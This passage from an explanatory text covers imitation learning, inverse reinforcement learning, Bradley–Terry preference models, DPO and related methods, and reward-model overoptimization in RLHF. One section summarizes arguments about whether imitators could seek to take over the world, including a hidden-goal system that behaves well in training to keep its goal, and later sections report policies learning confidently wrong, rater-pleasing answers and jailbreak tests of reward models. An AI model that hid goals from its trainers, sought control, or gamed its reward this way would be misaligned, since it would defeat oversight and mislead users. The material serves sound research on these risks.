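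This bound is useful only if u and ε are both small. On a cliff road one wrong turn can ruin the rest of the drive, so u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm avoids quadratic growth, even if it can question the demonstrator throughout. The ε in DAgger's bound is also a different quantity, the error rate over the situations the clones themselves reach, and keeping that at 1 percent may be harder. DAgger did beat earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. But labeling is awkward for human demonstrators, who have to say how they would steer while something else is steering.

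Robots face a worse version of the problem because their actions are continuous quantities, such as the angle of a joint. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the demonstrator acts smoothly and the physical system tends to settle after a disturbance. Their proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart using only the demonstrations. A policy that copies the demonstrator well enough on one will destabilize the other. The result also covers IRL if the learner cannot act in the environment.

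As a partial remedy, many robots now predict a short run of actions at once, which is called action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) starts from the case where error grows exponentially and can double with each step, or grow about a thousandfold in ten. Chunking reduces this growth, but so does a policy that acts at every step on a slightly old observation. The gain therefore seems to come more from predicting actions from past states than from making fewer decisions.

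### Copying and inferring goals from the same demonstrations

Behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can both learn from a year of walks by the person who absent-mindedly takes the long road to the shop one day in ten. If the town stays the same, inferring the reward gains little. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds nearly identical guarantees for the two methods when actions have predictable results and each method's assumptions hold. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) uses a formulation that covers both methods and concludes that cloning is the easier problem. Cloning only has to fit the choices, while IRL also has to find values that satisfy the equation linking each action's value to the rewards that follow.

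Inferring the reward takes extra work, but it helps when something changes. If the city closes the short road, the clone has no record of what the walker would do, while a learner with the right reward can plan a new route. Kang and colleagues have businesses in mind. A clone of a shop's customers predicts what they buy today, but to know how they would respond to a coupon, the firm needs to estimate what they value.

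However, the rewards that fit the old walks can imply different detours, depending on whether they give any value to the park. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) explain that some existing methods pick any reward that fits, which often fails in the new setting, while others guard against the worst candidate and can be too cautious. They prefer to average over the candidates, but they show that even the obvious average is biased, because giving equal weight to every reward within fixed limits makes some behaviors more likely than others before anyone has watched the walker.

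A perfect clone repeats the walker's occasional lapses, but an engineer can remove them by having the clone always take the most common action. The same change makes a clone of the dieter worse, because the dieter takes the biscuit four times out of five and the clone would now take it every time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can discard the kinds of mistakes its human model describes, but it treats all other mistakes as preferences.

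*SPLASH!* (2025) presents IRL as a way to get optimal behavior from flawed demonstrations by recovering what the demonstrator intended. But Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that standard IRL methods stay close to the demonstrator's level because they look for a reward that makes the demonstrations appear near-optimal. Their method, T-REX, adds a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. It trains a network to give higher total reward to the better demonstrations, then trains a policy on that reward. On simulated robots and Atari games, the policy often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. In the robot tests, however, the demonstrations came from half-trained policies and were ranked by their true scores, which is better information than most people could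 supply.

### Language models as clones

A large language model starts out as a behavioral clone of the people who wrote its training text. In pretraining, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue with a smaller set of example answers to users' requests, many written for the purpose. Compounding error is milder in language models than in robotics. Simchowitz and colleagues note that with discrete choices such as tokens it grows at most polynomially, and that under the usual training objective a longer task may do no harm.

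The clones also copy people's mistakes. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer with a popular falsehood, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. A larger network predicts human text more accurately, including the myths in it. Developers now train their models much further after pretraining, so these figures are evidence about cloning but only weak evidence about current chatbots. Models can also copy biases in reasoning. Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models, like people, judge an argument's logic partly by whether its conclusion is believable.

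Fine-tuning on written answers can give a model a fault that the writers don't have. A writer who looks up a composer's birthday states it confidently. A network that never stored the date learns from this example to state dates confidently, much as the clone without sound learned to brake for no reason. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that a model became more likely to make things up as it learned fine-tuning examples containing facts new to it.

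### Whether an accurate imitator is safe

Some researchers see copying people as a safety advantage. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and imitation training strongly penalizes poor imitations. Their argument covers only extinction, not other harms such as fraud by an accurate copy of a swindler.

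They then answer six arguments for danger. They reconstruct one of these, the "attention director" argument, from a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The argument is that predicting a person very well sometimes requires choosing what to attend to and think about, and these choices serve the goal of accurate prediction. Control over humanity and its resources would help with most goals, so the part of the network that makes the choices would try to get it.

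Cohen and Hutter first observe that getting the next prediction right is a very short-term goal, and world domination would do little to help achieve it. Their main reply is that this part of the network could hold either of two beliefs about its choices: that they affect only the current calculation, or that they affect a computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. Both beliefs fit its whole experience, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect outside until it finishes. The first belief is simpler, so a good learner should settle on it and have no reason to interfere with the world.

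One objection is that a system that predicts people must already have a detailed model of Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter reply that this model covers only the choices the system actually makes. To plan, the system must also work out the consequences of choices it rejects, and connecting those choices to the model of Earth adds complexity. Their argument is plausible, but it depends on a general preference for simple beliefs, and they offer no experiment on trained networks.

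Their other replies also turn on what training rewards:

- David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator might learn the optimal version. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human action in the data is optimal in the relevant sense, which would include seizing power to make sure of success. A system clever enough to take over the world should be able to notice the difference.
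- Hubinger and colleagues described a system with a hidden goal that behaves well in training so that training leaves the goal intact. In an imitator, Cohen and Hutter argue, the hidden planner would contribute only a constant "yes, imitate the human", and training would tend to replace it with something more useful. They hold this view less firmly because it depends on the network's design.
- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that an imitator of people who plan must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but reply that a plan computed in order to predict a person is only a set of numbers until something carries it out.
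- In a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen, an AI comes to act out the part of a superintelligence. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author could not write a plan that really works, so neither could a good imitation of one.

The remaining argument, from Christiano, involves beings in a simulated universe who feed the predictor false data. Cohen and Hutter think this explanation of the data is too complicated for a good predictor to give it much weight.

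Compounding error points to a weakness in the basic argument, which assumes that the imitator imitates well. Training establishes this only for situations like those in the data. Nobody in the data has had the chance to take over the world, so an imitator given that chance would be extrapolating. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already proposed a safeguard similar to DAgger. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to hand the decision to the demonstrator. They prove that, if the demonstrator is always available to take over, any event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge has a bounded probability under the imitator, and the requests for help quickly become rare.

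The reassurance also covers only pure imitators, and Cohen and Hutter regard capable systems that plan for the long term as a serious extinction risk. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all the leading language models as reinforcement learners that are penalized for straying from a purely predictive base model. They prove that when the base model is an ideal predictor of a trusted person, the penalty does not reliably restrain an advanced agent. Such a predictor has to give some probability to strange behavior in unfamiliar situations, so the penalty leaves a reward-seeking agent room to behave strangely too. They write that today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they fine-tuned a language model and found signs that the result matters in practice.

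### Removing the model of the person

In IRL, an engineer can replace one formula for human choice with another and keep the rest of the method. Behavioral cloning has no separate formula to replace, because the trained network is both the model of the person and the whole system. An engineer can still change the demonstrator. For Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues copied a near-optimal planning program, so their clone contained no model of human play. This works when a program can already do the task and the clone only has to do it faster or with less information. No program writes good answers to open-ended questions without having learned from human text, so a language model trained on another model's answers still copies people indirectly.

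## The Bradley–Terry assumption in learning from preference comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning and behavioral cloning need someone who can do the task. RLHF instead relies on comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. Someone who could not write a good summary of a court ruling may still be able to say which of two summaries is clearer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that people often find comparing two answers far easier than giving each a calibrated score.

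Training a policy requires a score for each answer, but raters only choose the better answer in each comparison. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the main explicit model of human judgment in RLHF.

### From comparisons to scores

Suppose that every answer has a hidden score r. Each time a rater reads an answer, they form an impression of it equal to r plus a random error, and they pick the answer that made the better impression. How often they pick the better answer depends on the shape of the errors. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, then

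P(A ≻ B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function. Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The higher-scored option has a 73 percent chance if the gap is 1 and a 95 percent chance if the gap is 3. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that Bradley–Terry is the Gumbel case of a more general family of models.

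The Bradley–Terry model is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with scores in place of values and β set to 1. If a person picks A over B 80 percent of the time, their choices alone don't determine whether they value A much more and choose noisily, or value it slightly more and choose with less noise. Fixing β at 1 resolves this by assumption.

To fit the scores, developers train a network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For a comparison with winner w and loser l, the loss is

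loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

The loss is small when the winner's score is well above the loser's.

If raters prefer B to A 60 percent of the time, the loss is lowest when σ(r_B − r_A) = 0.6, which makes the score gap ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. The model also predicts preferences for pairs that nobody compared. Adding score gaps multiplies the odds, so if 60 percent also prefer C to B, the predicted odds of C over A are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. A developer can therefore score many answers after comparing a small share of the possible pairs, if people's preferences do combine this way.

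### Three answers in a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score, and no set of scores fits raters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. From the first two preferences, the model predicts odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, but the raters favor C by 2 to 1.

Training still produces scores. When the loss is at its minimum, the model predicts the correct total number of wins for each answer. Here each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall, and only equal scores match those totals. The fitted model therefore predicts 50 percent for every pair, although the raters favored one answer by 2 to 1 in each. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, the same as for guessing, while a model that treated each pair separately would reach 0.637. A developer who saw only the loss could easily attribute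 the higher value to careless raters.

Pukdee and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the data violate the model, training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones by average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. The fit can be exact if winners and losers are drawn independently from two pools, as when a developer pairs answers from a good text generator with answers from a bad one. An exact fit is not guaranteed when people choose the winners.

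### Whether people's preferences form cycles

The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people choose in cycles, and many researchers took this as established for decades. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober challenged the evidence in *Transitivity of Preferences* with the story of a professor who meets a student three times a week. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two times in three. She teaches in a different building each day and always prefers the place nearest to where she has just taught, so her preferences on any given day contain no cycle.

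Anyone whose choices come from a changing mixture of consistent orderings has to satisfy a condition on every three options:

P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − P(x ≻ z) ≤ 1

The professor satisfies this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Regenwetter and colleagues tested it on Tversky's data and on data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found violations about as often as chance alone would produce.

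On this account people aren't incoherent, but Bradley–Terry still fails, because the professor's choices form the same cycle as the worked example. A group can produce this cycle without anyone changing their mind. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two in three prefer A to B, two in three prefer B to C, and two in three prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if there is no such cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, whose choices can also look cyclic when they come from several consistent orderings.

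There is some evidence that one person's preferences can form a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, gave 100 students choices between simple lotteries. One set consisted of a two-thirds chance of £15 and otherwise £3; a certain £10; and a one-third chance of £27 and otherwise £5. About 60 percent of the students chose in a cycle, both the first time and when they faced the same choices again later. Random switching between consistent orderings can produce cycles at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30 percent. However, Butler and Pogrebna designed the lotteries to provoke cycles, and in another set only 4 to 8 percent of students produced one.

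Cycles seem rarer in more ordinary judgments. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 252 people compared statements about their motives, and 8 percent of the triples were inconsistent. Even when they ordered ages, heights and weights, where a right answer exists, 2.6 percent were inconsistent. In a dataset of chatbot answers, disagreement between raters probably causes more misfit than cycles in a single rater's judgments.

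### Pooled scores as an election

Developers usually train one network on comparisons pooled from many raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the network's input, including the rater's identity. They prove that when hidden context is present, fitting Bradley–Terry ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by the share of voters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all rivals.

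A higher score raises an answer's predicted wins against every rival, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by predicted wins. Because predicted and actual win totals match, this is also their order by actual wins. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a network that can give any answer any score, so it holds only approximately in real training.

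Suppose that three raters rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Three of the five prefer A to B, and three of the five prefer A to C, so A would win a two-way vote against either. But all five prefer B to C, so B wins 70 percent of its comparisons on average, and A wins 60 percent. Bradley–Terry therefore gives B a score about 0.3 above A's and predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer B to A, although 60 percent prefer A. If the developer had left C out of the dataset, A would have scored higher than B.

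Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the three who favor A falsely say they prefer C to B, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, C 50 percent and B 40 percent, so A ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known feature of Borda count.

They also show that the answer most people prefer may not be the one with the greatest average benefit. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students. The well-off students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose this information annoys each of 80 well-off students by 1 unit and benefits each of 20 poorer ones by 50 units. Its average benefit is 9.2 units per student. But 80 percent of the comparisons favor an answer that omits it, so the Bradley–Terry score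 for including it is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 lower, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Under Bradley–Terry, an 80–20 split means that everybody has the same moderate preference and sometimes makes mistakes. But the same split can arise without mistakes if 80% of people always prefer one answer and 20% always prefer the other. Their comparisons record which answer they prefer but not by how much. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a similar case, in which the option with the highest total benefit never ranks first for any single query and Borda count does not select it.

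Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled scores rank answers by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That condition roughly holds for tired or hurried raters, but not for the students, because the grant information divides them and other answers may not. They also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They don't assume that average benefit is the ideal measure, since it could let a small group with extreme preferences dominate.

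### Several qualities in one score

Even a single rater may judge answers on more than one quality. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this with a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some raters chose the more helpful of two answers and others chose the less harmful. When one network is trained on both sets of comparisons, the criterion becomes hidden context, meaning that it affects the raters' choices but isn't given to the network.

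They tested the resulting scores on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with a safe answer and a harmful one. A network trained only on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52 percent of the time. One trained only on harmlessness data did so 4 percent of the time, but it did no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers to innocent questions. A network trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time.

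The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, trains the network to output a range of possible scores for each answer. These ranges also give a measure of hidden context, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves, with a lower share suggesting more hidden context. In one version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two together, even though the training data did not indicate that the raters had used two criteria.

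A developer can then score each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalizes answers that some raters would strongly object to. In the better of the two versions tested, this reduced how often the network ranked harmful answers higher from 25 to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. Without this pessimistic scoring, both distributional versions ranked harmful answers higher more often than the standard network did. The test covered only the scoring of existing answers, and no chatbot was trained on the new scores.

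### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Chidambaram and colleagues showed that if raters fall into types, comparisons between two answers are not enough in general to recover those types. For example, half the raters in one population might rank three answers A, B, C and half C, B, A. In another population, half might rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but the natural compromise is B in the first and C in the second, since nobody ranks those answers last. Asking each rater to rank all three answers would distinguish the two populations.

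In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) ask what a developer can learn from anonymous forced choices between a single pair of answers. A 50–50 split might mean that every rater is guessing, that half firmly prefer each answer, or that everyone considers the answers equal and picks one because the form requires it. The developer might respond by averaging out the noise, giving different users different answers, or asking users what they want. But the three situations produce identical data, so no test on the data can reliably distinguish them.

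Two changes to the form help. Asking the same rater twice separates guessing from firm disagreement, because guessers contradict themselves half the time and people with firm views repeat their answer. Subtracting the rate at which one rater disagrees with themselves from the rate at which two different raters disagree gives half the amount of lasting disagreement. Letting raters answer "neither" reveals ties that a forced choice hides. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this only on simulated data, and they assume that a rater's two answers are independent once their views are fixed. A real rater who remembers their earlier answer would look more certain than they are.

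*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of standard training methods. These methods cannot estimate how much raters differ when the data is anonymous, but they can when some pairs of judgments are known to come from the same person. A developer can also make up for missing data with assumptions. In a toy example in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), a learner recovers the preferences of two annotators without knowing who made which comparison, because it starts with the correct model of how the two behave. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the behavior alone does not determine that model.

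A 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Saravanan and colleagues, found that disagreement in preference datasets often reflects vague prompts, different tastes in style, or disputes over whether a chatbot should refuse, and not simply mistakes. Much of the information about these disagreements is lost before training starts.

### Dropping the reward network

In standard RLHF, the policy is trained to maximize the learned score minus λ times its KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model before this training. Under the optimal policy, the odds of writing A rather than B are the reference odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B) / λ), so the scale of the scores matters. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the multiplier is 1.5 at λ = 1 and 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, at λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.1, a policy that began with even odds would write A 98 percent of the time, even though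 40 percent of raters preferred B.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs this formula backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, the scores follow from the best policy, up to a constant that cancels. The gap r_w − r_l can therefore be replaced by λ·g, where

g = log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))

π is the policy in training and π_ref the reference. g measures how much more training has raised the winner's probability than the loser's. The objective is the Bradley–Terry loss with this substitution:

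DPO loss = −log σ(λ·g)

DPO removes the separate reward network and the reinforcement learning but keeps the model of human judgment. Each answer still has a score, now λ·log(π / π_ref), and the same formula links scores to choices. The loss therefore has the same form, so the Borda count result also applies to DPO.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summaries of online posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for standard RLHF. Later comparisons are less favorable to DPO. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report that standard RLHF does better when the comparisons lack variety. Standard RLHF can use its reward network to score new answers during training, while ordinary DPO learns only from the answers already in the dataset.

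Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods pursue the same goal if and only if the reference policy is good enough that the best policy under RLHF favors the answers people prefer. Suppose the reference writes the preferred answer once for every four times it writes the other. With the 60–40 preference and λ = 1, RLHF's best policy raises the odds of the preferred answer only from 1:4 to 1.5:4, so it still usually writes the answer most raters rejected. DPO can likewise lower its loss while the policy still favors the rejected answer.

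That danger is real, but the example doesn't support the "only if". DPO's loss on this pair is lowest at g = ln 1.5, which also gives odds of 1.5 to 4, so the two methods agree even though the reference is poor. The problem comes from the penalty they share. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that makes the policy favor the preferred answer, and report better benchmark results with it.

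### Dropping the logistic formula

Most datasets contain only one judgment for each pair, so the winner appears to win 100 percent of the time. Under the logistic formula, a 100 percent preference implies an infinite gap in score. DPO can therefore always lower its loss by pushing the winner further above the loser. Both probabilities can fall in the process, because the loss depends only on their ratio. Yang and colleagues cite Fisch and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO often ends with policies that give almost no probability even to the preferred answers.

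Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Azar and colleagues (2023), replaces the logistic formula with a squared error:

IPO loss = (λ·g − 1)²

If a share p of raters prefer one answer, the loss is lowest at λ·g = 2p − 1, where g is now positive when it favors that answer. The training target is therefore linear in p and never exceeds 1.

| Share preferring the answer | DPO's target for λ·g | IPO's target for λ·g |
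|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 100% | infinite | 1.00 |

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on small problems with only three possible answers. DPO's policy settled entirely on one answer however strong the penalty was, while IPO's kept some probability on the others. IPO does not assume that raters err according to a logistic curve, but it still reduces everyone's choices to an average share of wins, so it can't distinguish raters who disagree from raters who are guessing.

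Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), does without comparisons. It needs only a label, good or bad, for each answer. Its design borrows from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. Writing s for log(π / π_ref), scaled by a constant, and s₀ for the reference point, the objective is

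KTO loss = w₊·(1 − σ(s − s₀)) for a good answer, w₋·(1 − σ(s₀ − s)) for a bad one

The weights w₊ and w₋ let the developer give bad answers more importance than good ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat comparison-based methods on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Labels on single answers cannot form a cycle, but KTO replaces one explicit model of human judgment with another. The developer chooses the curve and the weights, and a rater with unusual tastes influences the labels as much as before.

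Other variants keep Bradley–Terry but let its scale vary between comparisons, on the idea that raters are surer of some choices than others. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) warns against treating a fitted scale as a measure of rater noise, since differences in answer length can also change it.

### Dropping the single score

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces an answer's single Bradley–Terry score with a probability for each of a fixed list of ratings. The chance that A beats B is then the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. If people disagree about an answer, its probabilities can peak at both a high and a low rating, which a Bradley–Terry score cannot represent. The paper claims gains in accuracy of 2.9 to 7.4 percent over earlier reward models, but its main comparison is between reward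 models built on different language models, so the gains may not come from the ratings.

A model of this kind can represent some cycles. Butler and Pogrebna describe three investments. The first pays 4 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 1, the second always pays 3, and the third pays 5 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 2. The first beats the second two times in three, the second beats the third two times in three, and the third beats the first five times in nine. Ratings could be distributed in the same way. But Steinhaus and Trybula showed that the lowest win rate in such a cycle cannot exceed about 62 percent, so the model cannot represent the two-in-three cycle.

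*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each answer as a vector, a list of numbers, and computes the preference between two answers from both vectors. With two numbers per answer, three answers can sit at equal distances around a circle so that each beats the next. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) combines an ordinary score with such a cyclic part. In its artificial test data, one answer beats three others, and those three form a cycle. Accuracy first rose from 50 to about 75 percent, which a model can reach by identifying the best answer and guessing on the rest, and then to 100 percent as the model learned the cycle. These tests show that the models can learn cycles, but not whether real raters produce enough of them to matter.

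Nash learning from human feedback, from Munos and colleagues (2023), also changes what the policy is trained to do. A network predicts P(y ≻ y′) for any two answers without giving either a score. Training then becomes a game in which each of two policies tries to write answers that beat the other's:

max over π, min over π′ of: average P(y ≻ y′) − λ·KL(π, π_ref) + λ·KL(π′, π_ref)

Here y comes from π and y′ from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing. In the two-in-three cycle with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time, as a policy trained on three equal scores would. With the five raters and a negligible penalty, Nash learning chooses A, which beats either rival 60 percent of the time, while RLHF chooses B, which has the higher average.

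Nash learning removes the assumption that answers have scores, but its learned model of what raters prefer still averages over the raters. It would also omit the Pell Grant information, because 80 percent of students prefer an answer without it. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that averaging can make an answer some people love and others hate look the same as one everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average in the game with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. In their experiments, the resulting policies won about as many comparisons overall and did better on safety. Their main version applies the extra weight to the rival answers a policy may face. To protect a minority of raters, a developer would have to apply it to groups of raters, which requires knowing or assuming who belongs to which group.

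## Reward models in RLHF as predictors of raters' approval

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to raters' comparisons, then train a policy on the model's scores. These scores replace the raters' judgments for most of that training.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of RLHF in 2017. People without special training watched pairs of short clips from Atari games or of simulated robots and picked the better one. A network learned a reward from their choices, and a policy trained on that reward. People judged less than 1 percent of what the policy did. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used the method to train language models to summarize online posts. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to general requests in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter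 InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

InstructGPT's developers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, which is behavioral cloning. The fine-tuned model then generated several answers to each prompt, and raters ranked them. The developers altered another GPT-3 model to output a single number and trained it as the reward model, using the Bradley–Terry loss to give higher-ranked answers higher scores. Finally, they trained the policy to generate answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model.

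Developers have since added other sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals affect how the final model behaves.

A reward model replaces the raters during optimization because the process needs far more judgments than people can give. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, a simpler method in which a model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward model score. The largest n was 60,000, and a rater who spent one minute on each answer would need 1,000 hours to judge that many for a single prompt.

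The reward model simulates a rater's verdict, but not the process of reaching it. A rater who doubts a claim can look it up, whereas the reward model scores the answer based on its training on similar answers.

### How training amplifies a small bias

If 60 percent of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a plain correct one, the reward model learns a score gap of about 0.405 in favor of the wrong answer. Let λ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, be 0.1. A policy that starts out equally likely to give either answer then ends up favoring the wrong one by about 58 to 1, which means it gives the wrong answer 98 percent of the time.

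The result depends on where the policy starts and on how strong the bias is. With λ = 0.1 throughout:

| Raters who prefer the wrong answer | Policy that starts at 50% wrong | Policy that starts at 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | ends at 60% | ends at 1.5% |
| 55% | ends at 88% | ends at 7% |
| 60% | ends at 98% | ends at 37% |

Best-of-n sampling picks the answer with the highest reward model score, so the size of the gap between scores makes no difference. If half of a model's answers are wrong in a way raters favor, at least one of six samples will be wrong 63 times in 64, and a wrong answer will be picked whether 51 percent or 90 percent of raters prefer it.

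A larger λ would weaken the effect, but it would weaken the influence of the raters' correct judgments just as much, because the penalty does not depend on whether an answer is true.

The reward model in this example makes no mistake. Raters prefer the wrong answer 60 percent of the time, and the network predicts exactly that. So a high score can mislead for two separate reasons:

score − quality = (score − approval) + (approval − quality)

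Approval here means the score that a perfect predictor of the raters would give. Prediction error arises when the reward model mispredicts the raters, and judgment error arises when the raters misjudge the answer. More comparisons from the same raters reduce only the prediction error.

### Overoptimization

Researchers have measured prediction error mostly by replacing human raters with a model. Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores, which they called gold, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90 percent of them. Then they optimized policies against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

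The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and a and b for fitted constants, the gain in gold score was close to

best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so going twice as far as the best stopping point, to four times the KL divergence, removes the whole gain. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results at n = 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

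Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise with a quarter of the gold score's variance, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.8 points of gold on average. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise behaves differently or something else causes the fall. One plausible explanation is that the proxy's errors grow as the policy moves toward answers unlike those in the comparisons.

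They also varied the amount of training data, the size of the policy and the KL penalty. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times over did not help, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but it didn't overoptimize more. The KL penalty, a common safeguard, acted only like stopping optimization early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

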